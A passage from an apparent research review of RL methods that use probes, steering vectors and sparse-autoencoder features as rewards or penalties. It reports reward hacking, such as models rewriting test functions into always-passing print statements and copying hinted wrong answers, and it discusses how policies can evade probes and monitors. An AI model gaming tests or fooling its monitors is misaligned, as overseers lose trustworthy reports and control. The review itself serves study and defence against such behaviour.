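These rules reward only corrections and retractions, so the policy gets no reward for standing by a true claim that the classification probe wrongly flags. In the main test, about 15 percent of flagged claims were true. A confident "correction" of one might score well, because the reward probes were trained only on interventions against unsupported claims, with no examples of corrections to true ones.

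Training lasted 360 steps with 32,768 interventions per step, nearly 12 million in all. The KL penalty had a weight of 0.02, far below the 0.145 needed to contain a rare exploit in the earlier idealized calculation. The team also replaced the reference model with the current policy every 192 steps, so the penalty didn't limit the total distance from the original Gemma. The KL penalty therefore probably wasn't what prevented exploitation here.

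### What the 58 percent consists of

Prasad and colleagues tested the model on 999 held-out prompts. The policy wrote 32 interventions for each flagged claim. A majority vote among them chose the action, and the reward probe picked the best intervention that took that action.

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained policy makes fewer false claims without any intervention | 10 |
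| Corrections placed in the text improve what the policy writes next | 35 |
| Interventions resolve the flagged claims themselves, on net | 13 |

If a developer deployed the trained model without the probes, only the 10 points would remain. The 35 points depend on inserting each intervention into the answer before the policy continues. After withdrawing a false date, a model is less likely to build on it and may also become more careful about the next date.

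Much of that effect occurs without the reward. Goodfire's article of the same title, *Features as Rewards*, reports that the untrained Gemma had a 24.9-point reduction in context when the probes flagged its claims and its own interventions were added to the text. Its total reduction was similar to the 31 percent that the trained policy achieved when its interventions were left out of the text. Training and selection by the reward probes thus account for a little under half of the 58 points. The flagging system and the untrained model's self-correction account for the rest.

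Training made the policy better at intervening. The share of successful interventions rose throughout the run, and the rate of full corrections was still rising at step 360. At the end, the flagging probes detected 56 percent of false claims. The policy properly corrected 22 percent of the detected claims, properly retracted 36 percent, and mishandled the other 42 percent.

The reward probes were also better than Gemma's own ratings at selecting successful interventions. For each false claim, the team sampled 256 interventions from the untrained model and chose among them using either the probes or the scores Gemma gave when asked to rate them from 1 to 10. Selection by the probes succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often, so the activations contained information about the quality of a correction that Gemma's ratings didn't capture. However, this tested only selection from a frozen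 policy, and nobody trained a policy on Gemma's ratings for comparison.

Cost was the main reason for using probes. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search as the reward would have cost about $344,000 for the first 300 steps. The probe rewards cost about $3,800.

### Side effects and the choice of grader

The trained policy made about as many checkable claims per answer as the original (63.4 versus 63.6), so its reduction in false claims didn't come from making fewer claims. With interventions placed in the text, the number fell to 59.1, which explains only a small part of the reduction. Gemini, shown 1,000 pairs of answers without interventions, chose the trained policy's answer 50.9 percent of the time.

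Scores on most of ten standard benchmarks moved by less than a point, but MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2 percent. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so a two-point drop is unlikely to be due to chance. The mathematics scores are less informative because the evaluation setup gave the original Gemma 23.3 percent on a test where its developers report 83.8. Repeated interventions also occasionally made an answer become incoherent.

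The team also tested whether the reward probes still worked after training. In best-of-32 selection, the rates of successful corrections and retractions hardly changed when the probes read the trained policy's activations instead of the frozen copy's. A developer can therefore run one model instead of two. Goodfire concludes that "changing behavior turns out to be far easier than changing representations". The test, which used a single seed, supports the narrower conclusion that the probes still worked after training that put no direct pressure on the policy's activations. The frozen copy computed the reward, so the policy could not increase its reward by changing its activations for a given text.

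The choice of grader is a larger worry. Gemini 2.5 Pro labeled the claims and interventions that trained the probes, and it also graded the final results, with the same prompts and tools. If the policy had found text that the probes wrongly rewarded but Gemini rejected, the rate of successful interventions would have fallen while the reward rose. That didn't happen, so RLFR does differ from the Countdown run. But if Gemini tends to accept a certain kind of confident correction, the probes would have learned to reward it, the policy would have learned to write it, and Gemini would have graded it as a success. Prasad and colleagues audited labels by hand, which reduces this risk, but a final evaluation by people or an unrelated model would be more convincing.

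### A penalty for taking shortcuts

RLFR rewards a good internal score, whereas Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, used an internal score to take reward away from responses that cheat. They trained small models with GRPO on LeetCode programming problems. Code that compiled received a reward of 0.5, and passing all the tests added 3 more. The models could also overwrite the function that ran the tests, though no prompt suggested it.

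Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct both eventually learned to cheat. For about ten steps they often rewrote the tests but earned little reward, because the new tests still contained checks that their own code failed. They then went back to trying to solve the problems, mostly without success. From about step 25 they replaced the tests with print statements that always pass, and this behavior soon dominated training. The pattern appeared in all five random seeds for each model. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update, cheating returned sooner, which suggests that the models cheated because they got too little reward from correct solutions.

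Their countermeasure, Advantage Modification, uses a steering direction for shortcuts. They wrote pairs of sentences that differ in attitude and have nothing to do with programming. In one pair, a worker paid by the number of support tickets closed either closes them without fixing anything or fixes the underlying problem. The direction is the difference in mean activation over 60 pairs. Projections onto it separated cheating from other responses with an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.51 to 0.57 for directions for verbosity, formality and code style.

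Each response's projection becomes a z-score within its group, z, measured in standard deviations from the group's average. Responses with z above zero lose reward in one of two ways:

additive: r′ = r − αz

multiplicative: r′ = r × (1 − α σ(z))

where r is the original reward, α sets the strength and σ is the logistic function. Responses with z at or below zero keep their reward. GRPO then computes advantages from r′ as usual.

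Wu and Tang say the activations come from the last token of the prompt. If so, every response to a prompt would have the same projection, and the penalty would have no effect. The penalty did have an effect, so the measurement must have included the response.

The formulas behave quite differently, as these calculated rewards show.

| Response | Original | Additive, α = 2 | Multiplicative, α = 1 | Multiplicative, α = 2 |
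|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful cheat, z = 1 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.94 | −1.62 |
| Honest failure that compiles, z = −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correct solution, z = −1 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Correct solution, z = 0.1 | 3.5 | 3.3 | 1.66 | −0.17 |

Only the last column makes this cheat worth less than an honest failure, which is usually the alternative on hard problems, where correct solutions are rare. The arithmetic fits the experiments with Phi-4-mini, where the rate of cheating fell from 84.0 to 24.9 percent as α went from 1 to 2 in the multiplicative version. The drawback is that correct solutions lose everything if their projection is even slightly above the group's average.

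The next table gives results after 200 steps. Wu and Tang measured cheating when the model could rewrite the test function, and accuracy when the function was locked.

| Training | Phi-4-mini: cheating (%) | Phi-4-mini: problems solved (%) | Llama-3.2-3B: cheating (%) | Llama-3.2-3B: problems solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No countermeasure | 99.9 | 1.2 | 78.9 | 1.9 |
| Language-model judge | 31.6 | 8.1 | 23.6 | 4.3 |
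| Additive penalty | 64.8 | 4.2 | 47.8 | 3.0 |
| Multiplicative penalty | 24.9 | 12.0 | 15.1 | 5.1 |
| Tests locked during training | 2.5 | 15.2 | 1.9 | 6.8 |

The multiplicative penalty also reduced cheating in two Qwen3 models, from 79.0 to 18.1 percent in one and from 75.2 to 16.0 percent in the other. The difference between the two formulas applied to the same direction was larger than the multiplicative penalty's lead over the judge, Claude 4.5 Haiku, so how the score entered the reward mattered more in this experiment than whether it came from activations or from a judge.

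The policy can still avoid the penalty. If every response in a group cheats, those with below-average projections keep the full 3.5, so training favors the cheats that the probe scores as least like shortcuts. Hiding a cheat this way wouldn't have improved the reported results, because Wu and Tang counted any rewriting of the tests as cheating. But it may partly explain why cheating persisted in 15 to 25 percent of responses. Wu and Tang acknowledge that locking the tests is better wherever possible. Their setup is a testbed for cheating that developers can't prevent that way.

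### Adding sparse features to a correctness reward

When a verifier can't be tampered with, an internal signal might still speed up learning. One attempt, described in an informal forum post, trained Qwen3.5-4B on GSM8K with a sparse-autoencoder reward added to the usual correctness reward. Using only 50 responses, the experimenter picked ten features that were more active in correct solutions and ten that were more active in wrong ones. The added reward was the difference between the two sets' activity at each token, with a weight of 0.1. Accuracy rose from 64 to 83 percent over 400 training steps, though the first 232 steps used too low a learning rate and produced no improvement.

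It is unclear how much of the 19-point gain came from the features, because there was no matching run trained on correctness alone. In an earlier, shorter comparison, training on correctness alone reached 74 percent after 100 steps and training with the features reached 76 percent, a difference well within chance on a 100-question test. Training with a reward from an ordinary direction for correctness, without the autoencoder, ended at about 65 percent. This larger gap is more interesting, but it comes from one run per reward on the same small test.

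Another weakness of choosing features by comparing good and bad responses is that the features may track other differences between the two groups, such as length or formatting. Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, trained an autoencoder on 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward attempts at reasoning problems. A chosen subset of its features separated the two groups cleanly. But the high-reward attempts were also longer, with a median of 1,211 words against 453, and more of them put a final answer in a box, 99 percent against 69 percent. A simple classifier using only counts of words and short phrases reached an AUROC of 0.75 on held-out text.

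Nagilla and colleagues conclude that most of the separation reflects whether a solution is complete, but their figures support a weaker claim. Length, a properly closed reasoning section and a boxed answer together gave an AUROC of 0.70, with wide variation between test splits. The word-based classifier scored 0.83 in the same kind of test even after the researchers removed digits and answer formatting from the text, so vocabulary carried information beyond those three cues. Either way, a feature that separates good solutions from bad ones may not represent good reasoning. A policy rewarded for activating such features might just learn to finish its answers. This can raise accuracy if the original model often stops too early, but the improvement ends once every answer is complete.

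### Using features to decide which tokens deserve credit

*SAEPO* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses sparse features in a more limited way, leaving the verifier's reward unchanged and adjusting the advantage token by token. Ordinary GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so training reinforces the digressions in a correct solution as much as its key step, and discourages the correct steps in a wrong solution along with its mistake.

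For each problem, the verifier sorts the sampled solutions into correct and incorrect ones. A frozen autoencoder converts the policy's activation at every token into features. The method then compares each token with the tokens of every other solution to the same problem, giving most weight to the closest matches, and computes

S = ρ × (average similarity to correct solutions − average similarity to incorrect solutions)

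The factor ρ is 1 when half the solutions are correct and shrinks as the split becomes lopsided. If two out of eight are correct, ρ is 0.5. After rescaling S over the batch to get Ŝ, the token's advantage is

A = (the response's ordinary advantage) + αŜ

where α is a weight. If all solutions to a problem are right or all are wrong, the adjustment is zero.

Zhao and colleagues trained three models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics and programming, using GRPO and a related algorithm, GSPO. Average accuracy improved in all twelve comparisons, by 0.5 to 6.6 percentage points. The sign of the adjustment matters, since with the sign reversed the smallest model averaged 25.5 percent on mathematics, compared with 35.6 percent under plain GRPO.

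The evidence that the signal has to be sparse is weaker. SAEPO averaged 38.7 percent across six tests, compared with 36.5 percent when raw activations were used in place of features. Almost all of that difference comes from the two smallest tests, AMC with 83 problems and AIME 2025 with 30. SAEPO solved seven more problems on AMC and one more on AIME 2025. Raw activations did slightly better on two of the other four tests.

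A more direct experiment edited single steps in the smallest model's solutions. In 304 edits that introduced an error, such as changing 8 × 3 = 24 to 8 × 3 = 25, the score of the changed tokens fell by an average of 0.58 standard deviations, and the policy's chance of reaching the right answer from that point fell from 74 to 17 percent. In 120 edits that repaired a mistake, the score rose by only 0.16 standard deviations, and the chance of success rose from 15 to 32 percent. The score therefore responds to correctness, and more strongly to new errors than to repairs.

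It also responds to other things. In wrong solutions to geometry problems, words such as "volume" and "pyramid" could still receive positive credit, and common words such as "we" lost credit in correct solutions. Zhao and colleagues prove that, in expectation, their adjustment credits each token with the change it makes to the expected score, whereas an exact policy gradient would use the change in the probability of success. The adjustment helps to the extent that these changes agree, which the proof doesn't guarantee.

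SAEPO recalculates its comparison at every step from freshly verified solutions. This may protect it from the kind of exploit seen on Countdown, where a fixed probe kept rewarding stock phrases that no longer went with correct answers. If a phrase became equally common in right and wrong solutions, similarity to the two groups would cancel and the phrase would no longer be rewarded. This follows from the formula, but no one has tested SAEPO against a version that keeps an old comparison fixed.

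### Editing a reward without touching activations

Steering a reward model aims to change one thing it rewards without changing the others. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) does this without steering or reading activations, by building the reward from separate parts. The researchers turned the document that sets out how Anthropic's Claude models should behave into a rubric of 329 items and used 89 of them. A language model scores each response on every item, and the reward is a weighted sum of the scores. The researchers fitted the weights to a model's rankings of responses, then changed selected weights by hand.

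For Gemma 3 12B, the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive, although the document discourages sycophancy. Such a preference would be hard to see in a steered reward model, but here it was visible in the sign of the weight. Gaebler and colleagues replaced the positive weight with a penalty, chose the highest-scoring response to each prompt from a fixed set of candidates, and fine-tuned the model on the chosen responses. They then asked the model to rate texts that the user supposedly liked or disliked. The stronger the penalty, the less the ratings depended on the user's opinion. This held for poems and mathematical solutions, which had appeared in training, and for arguments, which had not. Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B showed the same effect.

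This is a clearer success against sycophancy than the persona-vector penalty achieved, possibly because of how sycophancy was measured. The grader compared each response with new responses to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed, and scored how much the substance changed, so agreement that would have occurred anyway didn't count. Projecting onto a vector doesn't include this comparison.

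Other weights had predictable effects too. Rewarding conservative arguments more and liberal ones less shifted the models' political lean, including on topics left out of training. Rewarding helpfulness more made the models more helpful, but also more willing to help with harmful requests. In Gemma, increasing the helpfulness reward sometimes also made political answers more liberal, so the weights aren't fully independent.

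Choosing among existing candidates and then fine-tuning applies much less optimization pressure than reinforcement learning. Gaebler and colleagues leave open whether a policy trained with repeated updates would exploit errors in the rubric scores or shift to behavior that no item covers. Their results show that, under mild optimization, a targeted edit to a reward can produce the same targeted change in the policy. Steered scorers are intended to achieve this too, but by a different mechanism.

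### Why did these designs succeed where others failed?

Prasad and colleagues attribute RLFR's resistance to exploitation to the frozen copy and to the checks that keep the text natural. Other plausible reasons are the narrow task and the short training. The table compares the designs.

| Design | Check besides the internal signal | Model providing the activations | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, probe only | None | Regularly updated copy of the policy | Accuracy collapsed |
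| Countdown, probe times verifier | Verifier | Regularly updated copy of the policy | No collapse, no clear gain |
| Harm direction, long runs | None | Frozen copy | Harmless but useless answers |
| Sycophancy persona vector | Correct answers and a judge | Frozen copy | Projection fell, deference hardly changed |
| RLFR | Legibility and relevance, but not truth | Frozen copy | Fewer false claims |
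| Advantage Modification | Tests that the policy can rewrite | Apparently the policy itself | Less cheating |
| SAE reward on GSM8K | Verifier | The policy itself | Higher accuracy, cause unclear |
| SAEPO | Verifier | The policy itself | Modestly higher accuracy |

*An independent check* has the best experimental support. On Countdown, multiplying the probe's score by the verifier's was enough to prevent the collapse, with the same starting model and number of steps. A check isn't always sufficient, though, because the persona-vector reward included correct answers and a judge, and an unlimited projection outweighed both. RLFR shows that a check on the truth isn't always necessary, at least for 360 steps. Its checks on legibility and relevance would block the degenerate text that the harm direction ended up rewarding. It is unknown whether RLFR would fail without them, because its ablations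 left the reward intact and removed the selection among 32 samples and the placement of corrections in the text.

*A frozen reader* may help, but this is a conjecture. Freezing the reader rules out exploits that leave the words unchanged, but two designs with frozen readers still failed through changes in the policy's wording alone, and three with live readers did well or at least did no visible damage. None of these projects trained the same reward with both kinds of reader. In Advantage Modification, the shortcut direction barely moved during ordinary training or training that led to cheating, keeping a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 to the original. Wu and Tang measured this in models trained without the penalty, so the result doesn't show how training against the direction changes it.

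A narrow task also doesn't explain much by itself, since Countdown is narrower than anything in RLFR. The text the probe reads may matter more. RLFR's reward probes read the finished correction, including the new claim, whereas the Countdown probe read the reasoning but not the answer. This difference seems important, but it is untested.

*Short training* could matter, because the long runs with the harm direction show that a reward can work at first and fail later. But comparing numbers of steps between projects is misleading, because RLFR scored 32,768 interventions at every step, while Advantage Modification scored 256 programs. RLFR therefore kept working through a good deal of optimization. Its curves stop at step 360, and Prasad and colleagues accept that further training might lead the policy to evade the probes.

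RLFR differs from the persona-vector reward in two other important ways. Its reward stops rising once a probe's score reaches 0.95, which removes the policy's incentive to seek extreme scores. Its correction probe was also trained on nearly half a million graded examples of the behavior it would reward, including every common way of getting it wrong. Wu and Tang needed only 60 pairs of sentences, but they were penalizing one conspicuous kind of cheating. Recognizing a good correction on any subject is much harder, and nobody has retrained RLFR's probes on less data to see when the policy would begin to exploit them.

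## How does this differ from training against probes?

Most of the public debate about using a model's internals in training concerns probe penalties, which reduce a policy's reward when a probe detects something unwanted in the policy's activations. A steered scorer also depends on activations, but they usually belong to a different model and serve a different purpose. The table compares the typical forms.

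| | Steered scorer | Probe penalty |
|---|---|---|
| What happens to the activations | Steering changes them on the way to the score | The probe only reads them |
| Whose activations they are | A frozen judge's or reward model's | The policy's own, or a frozen copy's |
| What the signal stands for | Quality, or one desirable trait | Usually misconduct |
| What developers lose if it fails | A reward | A reward, and perhaps a monitor |

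Real designs mix the columns. RLFR, for instance, reads a frozen copy of the policy and rewards good corrections.

Steering activations just before a linear reward head can amount to reading them with a probe. Removing a direction there only changes the head's weights, so the steered scorer is itself a linear probe on the unedited activations. A comment under Nanda (2026), *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, makes the related point that a reward model with a linear head is basically a probe on the final activation. Steering at an earlier layer doesn't reduce to a single direction, because nonlinear layers follow it. Even there, Sparse Attention Vectors came within a few points of the steered judge by reading a frozen model without steering it. Which model the activations come from matters more than whether they are steered or only read.

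It also matters whether the signal detects misconduct or scores quality. Once a policy stops triggering a yes-or-no detector of misconduct, the penalty is zero for every response, and only the rest of the reward affects training. A graded quality score keeps rewarding small improvements up to the top of its scale, where its errors do the most damage. However, a detector doesn't specify what makes a response good, so a policy can avoid the penalty with text that is merely not bad.

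If a policy exploits a flaw in a steered judge, the reward is wrong and the policy probably gets worse. Developers may also lose a way to check the finished model if the policy learns to evade a probe on its own activations. A vector from an unrelated judge couldn't be used for that check because it belongs to a different activation space. But if the judge is made from a copy of the policy, developers might use the same vector to steer the judge and monitor the policy.

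### Text and representation

Let s(M, y) be the score obtained when model M reads text y. Training turns the original policy M₀ into M₁ and its typical text y₀ into y₁. If the policy reads its own text, the change in score splits into two parts:

s(M₁, y₁) − s(M₀, y₀) = [s(M₀, y₁) − s(M₀, y₀)] + [s(M₁, y₁) − s(M₀, y₁)]

The first bracket is the effect of writing differently, and the second is the effect of representing the same text differently. In the persona-vector run, about three quarters of the fall in the projection came from changes in the text, the only part that could affect the reward from the frozen reader.

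A steered judge with fixed weights leaves only the text route open, whichever way the developers steer it. They would reopen the representation route if they rebuilt the judge from the latest policy each round, as Yeung and Ramaswamy did with the reader in the Countdown runs.

An ordinary policy gradient does not differentiate through the reward, so it puts no direct pressure on the model's representations. Backpropagating a loss through the probe does put direct pressure on them, even when the text is held fixed.

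*The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* (2026), a forum essay, ranks four arrangements by how much they improve behavior relative to how much they damage the interpretability tool. Backpropagating through the probe ranks last. Adding the probe's score to a reinforcement learning reward is better, reading the score from a frozen model is better still, and the best would be an architecture that keeps what a system believes separate from what it values. A steered judge belongs in the same category as the frozen model. The essay argues for this ranking but doesn't test it. The ranking also concerns damage to the tool, so a reward can rank high and still be easy to exploit.

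### Losses that pass through the probe

Penalizing a policy with a detector can teach it to evade the detector instead of being honest. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, Libon, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on a loss that passes through probes on the models' own activations. When they kept the probes fixed, the probe loss fell to zero, but harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1 for every model. When they kept updating the probes during training, harmfulness fell substantially and general usefulness stayed close to its original level.

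Training against updated probes also made Qwen3-14B more honest. On a test of whether a model under pressure contradicts beliefs it has already stated, its honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a linear probe and to 0.75 with the best of the more elaborate detectors. Its answers remained coherent. In the harmfulness runs, however, the models at the selected checkpoints explicitly refused at most 1 percent of harmful requests. Instead they changed the subject, gave answers with no usable content, or produced disrupted text. Libon and colleagues attribute this to the objective, which doesn't specify what a good response looks like.

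"Frozen" has two meanings here. Libon and colleagues' frozen probes had fixed weights but read a model that was changing, whereas in RLFR both the probe and the model it reads are fixed. The failure of the first kind is therefore no evidence against the second. A steered scorer is normally of the second kind, with a fixed vector inside a fixed judge.

This experiment didn't test whether it would help to keep updating the vector. Libon and colleagues attribute their result to representations shifting during fine-tuning, a shift that an updated probe tracks. A frozen judge's representations don't shift, so that explanation doesn't apply to it. The policy's text does shift, which is a separate reason to recompute the vector.

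Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, had expected regularly retraining the probes to be more dangerous than keeping them fixed. He reasoned that retraining puts pressure on whether a property can be probed at all, whereas after training against a fixed probe, one can probably fit another. Libon and colleagues found that the properties could still be probed. Linear probes fitted from scratch after training against updated ones detected harmfulness with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 for the two original models, and dishonesty with 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99. The test data came from the same distribution as the probes' training data, and the researchers leave open whether the result would hold under stronger optimization. Nanda's concern hardly applies to a steered judge, because recomputing a vector inside the judge puts no direct pressure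 on the policy's representations.

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, tried both kinds of training on Gemma-3-1B. In the version closer to a steered scorer, the model wrote five replies to each toxic comment, and they used a probe on the original model's activations to pick the least and most toxic. They then trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one. In the other version, they fine-tuned the model on toxic comments and added the probe's output to the loss, with gradients passing through the probe.

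| Training | Toxic replies (%) | AUROC of the training probe | AUROC of newly fitted probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, text classifier picks the pairs | 11 | not applicable | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe picks the pairs | 14 | 0.977 | 0.926 |
| DPO, ten probes pick the pairs | 15 | 0.987 | 0.992 |
| Fine-tuning on toxic text, no probe | 38 | 0.974 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning on toxic text, probes in the loss | 35 | 0.942–0.958 | 0.957–0.973 |

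The original model gave 22 or 23 percent toxic replies. Using a probe to pick the pairs thus lowered toxicity, and the probe still worked afterward. Putting probes in the loss lowered toxicity by only 3 points compared with fine-tuning alone, and the training probes became slightly less accurate. With 100 test prompts and one seed, the 3-point difference is three replies and could easily be chance.

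Wehner and Fritz suggest that DPO preserved the probe because distinguishing chosen from rejected replies by their probe scores encourages the model to keep the features that the probe reads. That explanation doesn't fit the method, because the DPO loss contains two texts and a label for which is better, and the model receives no more information about the probe's activations than about the text classifier's. A simpler explanation is that this kind of training put no direct pressure on the probe, and that the low figure for the text classifier reflects noise or a different choice of pairs. If a steered judge picked the pairs, its vector would also have no direct influence on the policy's activations.

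### A benchmark with a loophole in the tests

Wong, Engels, Nanda and colleagues (2025) compared ways of preventing reward hacking during reinforcement learning in *Steering RL Training*. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on LeetCode problems, with essentially the same loophole that Wu and Tang later used, which let a response redefine the function that runs the tests. Correct formatting earned 0.5 reward points, and passing the tests earned 3 more. Before training, the model exploited the loophole, or tried to, in 0.09 percent of responses. After 200 steps without a countermeasure, it cheated 79 percent of the time, while models trained without the loophole cheated about 0 percent of the time.

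Wong and colleagues fitted the probe, a logistic regression on one layer, to the original model's activations on cheating and honest responses. It reached a held-out AUROC of 0.99, and they set its threshold to wrongly flag 5 percent of honest responses. The cheating examples came from models that had already learned to cheat, so the probe, like the steered judge in PreferenceHack, was built with examples of the problem it was meant to prevent.

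They either subtracted 3 points from flagged responses (a *penalty*) or dropped them from the update (*screening*). They ran each method with three seeds and did not differentiate through the probe in either.

With the penalty, the trained models cheated 0 percent of the time, and no run contained more than three cheating responses out of roughly 51,000. With screening, cheating took over in one of the three runs. Screening removes the reward for a flagged response but doesn't make that response less likely, and related behavior that isn't flagged can keep becoming more common. Even with a perfect monitor, models trained with screening ended up cheating 0.9 percent of the time.

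The probe did better than a monitor with 90 percent accuracy, even though the probe was only 80 percent accurate during the penalty runs. Wong and colleagues made that monitor by randomly flipping the labels of a perfect one. With it, the penalty left an average of 15 percent cheating, and one of the three runs failed. Wong and colleagues suggest that the probe may have done better because it detects precursors of cheating.

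There is also an arithmetical reason. Accuracy counts false alarms and missed cheats alike, but only missed cheats get rewarded. The penalty runs contained almost no cheating, so nearly all of the probe's errors must have been false alarms, at about four times the intended rate. The flipped labels, by contrast, let one cheat in ten through. If a monitor misses a fraction m of cheats, a cheat earns on average

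0.5 × (1 − m) + 3.5 × m = 0.5 + 3m

With m = 0.1 that is 0.8, more than the 0.5 for an honest failure, so training favors cheating whenever correct solutions are rare. A penalty P removes the advantage only if it is greater than 3/(1 − m), which is 3.33 here. Wong and colleagues propose 4, and warn that a larger penalty also does more harm when it is applied to code that doesn't cheat.

They also tested a language model as the monitor. Claude Haiku 4.5 was right only about half the time during training but caught 85 to 95 percent of cheats. It still gave protection when used as a penalty, though the policy learned less programming than with the probe. It failed in two of three runs when used as a screen. In the runs where cheating took over, the monitors' accuracy fell by about 16 points from start to end. Some of those runs used the language-model monitor, which reads only text, so this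 kind of decline isn't limited to probes. There were too few runs to establish the cause.

The probe's success is somewhat encouraging for steered scorers, but the tests still supplied the main reward, and the probe could only reduce it. A steered judge could be used the same way, with a threshold on its probability of "Yes". When the judge supplies the whole reward, as the Activation RM is meant to, any error in its scores can affect what the policy learns.

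### When the cheating is obvious

A probe is worth using only if it gives developers information they can't get from the text. In an informal experiment described in a forum post, the experimenter trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on simple sums, using a checker with a planted bug that made it also accept the answer obtained by treating every minus sign as a plus. The model never learned to exploit the bug without help. The experimenter then printed the wrong total in the prompt as a hint, showed an example that copied it, and made the sums longer. Within about five training steps, true accuracy fell from 64 percent to zero and every answer copied the hint.

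A linear probe distinguished copied from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.998, but a program that compared the answer with the hint was right every time, and classifying by the size of the number alone gave an AUROC of 0.98. Before the model began to write, when a warning would have been most useful, the probe's AUROC was 0.565, close to chance.

The experimenter next tried to produce a better-disguised hack by requiring at least four lines of working. Hacking nearly vanished, and honest accuracy rose from 78 to 91 percent. The post concludes that where a verifier is possible, hacks tend to be either obvious in the output or too unlikely for the policy to find. One tiny model with one seed can't establish that in general. The LeetCode benchmark has a similar limitation, though, since the full test suite catches every cheat there and outperformed the probe.

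The same comparison applies to steered scorers. If a regular expression or a hidden test can catch the fault, a steered scorer uses more compute to do the same job. The case for using one is strongest when no such check exists, such as when judging whether advice is honest or a summary is good. Neither experiment covers those cases.

### Does training on interpretability ruin it?

*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) quotes two versions of the critics' argument against such training. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability". In 2025 Zvi Mowshowitz called training on interpretability "the most forbidden technique". He argued that developers may train on a model's final output, but never on the method that produced it or on the tools that reveal that method, because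 they need those tools to detect misbehavior.

Taken literally, this rule permits a steered judge, because the judge reads the policy's output and developers steer the judge's activations, not the policy's. The rule would forbid a judge that also scores the policy's written reasoning, since reasoning is part of the method. If the judge is a copy of the policy, training could also favor text that shifts the readings of a monitor using the same vector, even though the reward isn't computed from the policy's activations. Outside these cases, training against a steered judge may make its scores unreliable, which is the ordinary problem with reward models.

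Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay published shortly before the RLFR results, replies that the outcome depends on the design. It concedes that naively backpropagating through a probe teaches the model to fool the probe, but it offers RLFR as a counterexample, because the probes there still worked after the policy was trained against a frozen reader. A steered judge is also frozen, so it already has this protection. But freezing the reader protects the monitor more than the reward, since the harm direction and the persona vector failed as rewards even with a frozen reader.

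Goodfire also recommends "not fighting backprop", meaning that designers shouldn't try to block something that the rest of the training rewards. According to Nanda, an intervention has to be extremely robust if breaking it is the only way to do well on the task, but if the model has a good alternative, breaking the intervention only has to be slightly harder than learning the alternative. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* adds that when a probe starts out accurate, nearly all the responses that pass it are innocent, so training mostly reinforces those.

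The argument is sound only up to a point, as the rewards from the LeetCode benchmark show. Suppose 100 responses pass the monitor, of which 20 are correct solutions, 79 are honest failures and one is a missed cheat. The correct solutions and the cheat earn 3.5, and the failures earn 0.5. An ideal KL-penalized policy preserves the ratio between equally rewarded responses, so under strong optimization about one response in 21 is a cheat. If the problems are so hard that only one of the 100 is correct, and the same monitor still misses one cheat, about half of the policy's responses are cheats.

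A steered judge that gives graded scores lacks even the protection of the first case. If it scores the 20 good responses between 0.7 and 0.9 and the one bad response 0.95, strong optimization converges on the bad one. Initial accuracy helps much less when the score also ranks the responses that pass. Developers could restore some of the protection by capping the score, as RLFR does, but good and excellent responses would then get the same score.

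Byrnes accepts the critics' conclusion for straightforward training of language models, but describes a kind of system that would avoid the usual failure, in which the reward depends on what the system believes but learning from the reward changes only what it wants. The reward then doesn't directly train the representation being read to become misleading. A steered judge meets this condition more fully than Byrnes's example, the human brain, because the judge and the policy are separate networks. About a week after publication, Byrnes added a correction that applies fully to steered judges. If the policy happens to produce a response that scores well for the wrong reason, the policy gradient will make that response more common. The gradient can also move the policy toward such a response through intermediate ones that earn partial reward.

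Goodfire proposes keeping an independent check by using some interpretability tools for training and others for testing. Training tools have to use little compute, whereas a test before deployment can be slow and thorough. Goodfire acknowledges that many successful tools share assumptions about how models represent things, which limits their independence, and that all such solutions are still hypothetical. Nanda makes a similar point about variety, since a nonlinear probe may still work when a linear one fails. He also doubts that interpretability is reliable enough yet to be worth protecting as a test. A critic in the comments replies that this gets the burden of proof backwards, because companies will adopt a technique that seems to work without first making sure they have a detector it hasn't compromised.

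Steered scorers make the separation easier in one way, because their reward puts no direct pressure on the policy's activations and probes on the policy can still be used for testing. But the same text can mislead more than one reader, which makes the separation harder. One commenter on Nanda's essay guesses that reinforcement learning against a probe will defeat other probes too, whereas backpropagation may defeat only the probe in the loss. Nobody has measured this for steered judges, but if the guess is right, a second judge built from the same model and the same 130 labeled examples would be a poor check on the first. Human raters, or a judge built from another model with newly labeled examples, would be less likely to share the first judge's mistakes.

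## What if the policy is steered instead of the scorer?

A steering vector can shape training without being part of the scoring. In steered rollouts, the vector steers the policy as it generates text, so the policy can't earn reward by raising a projection or exploiting a steered judge. It can still exploit the verifier that grades its text, and behavior learned under steering might disappear when the vector is removed.

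### Steered rollouts

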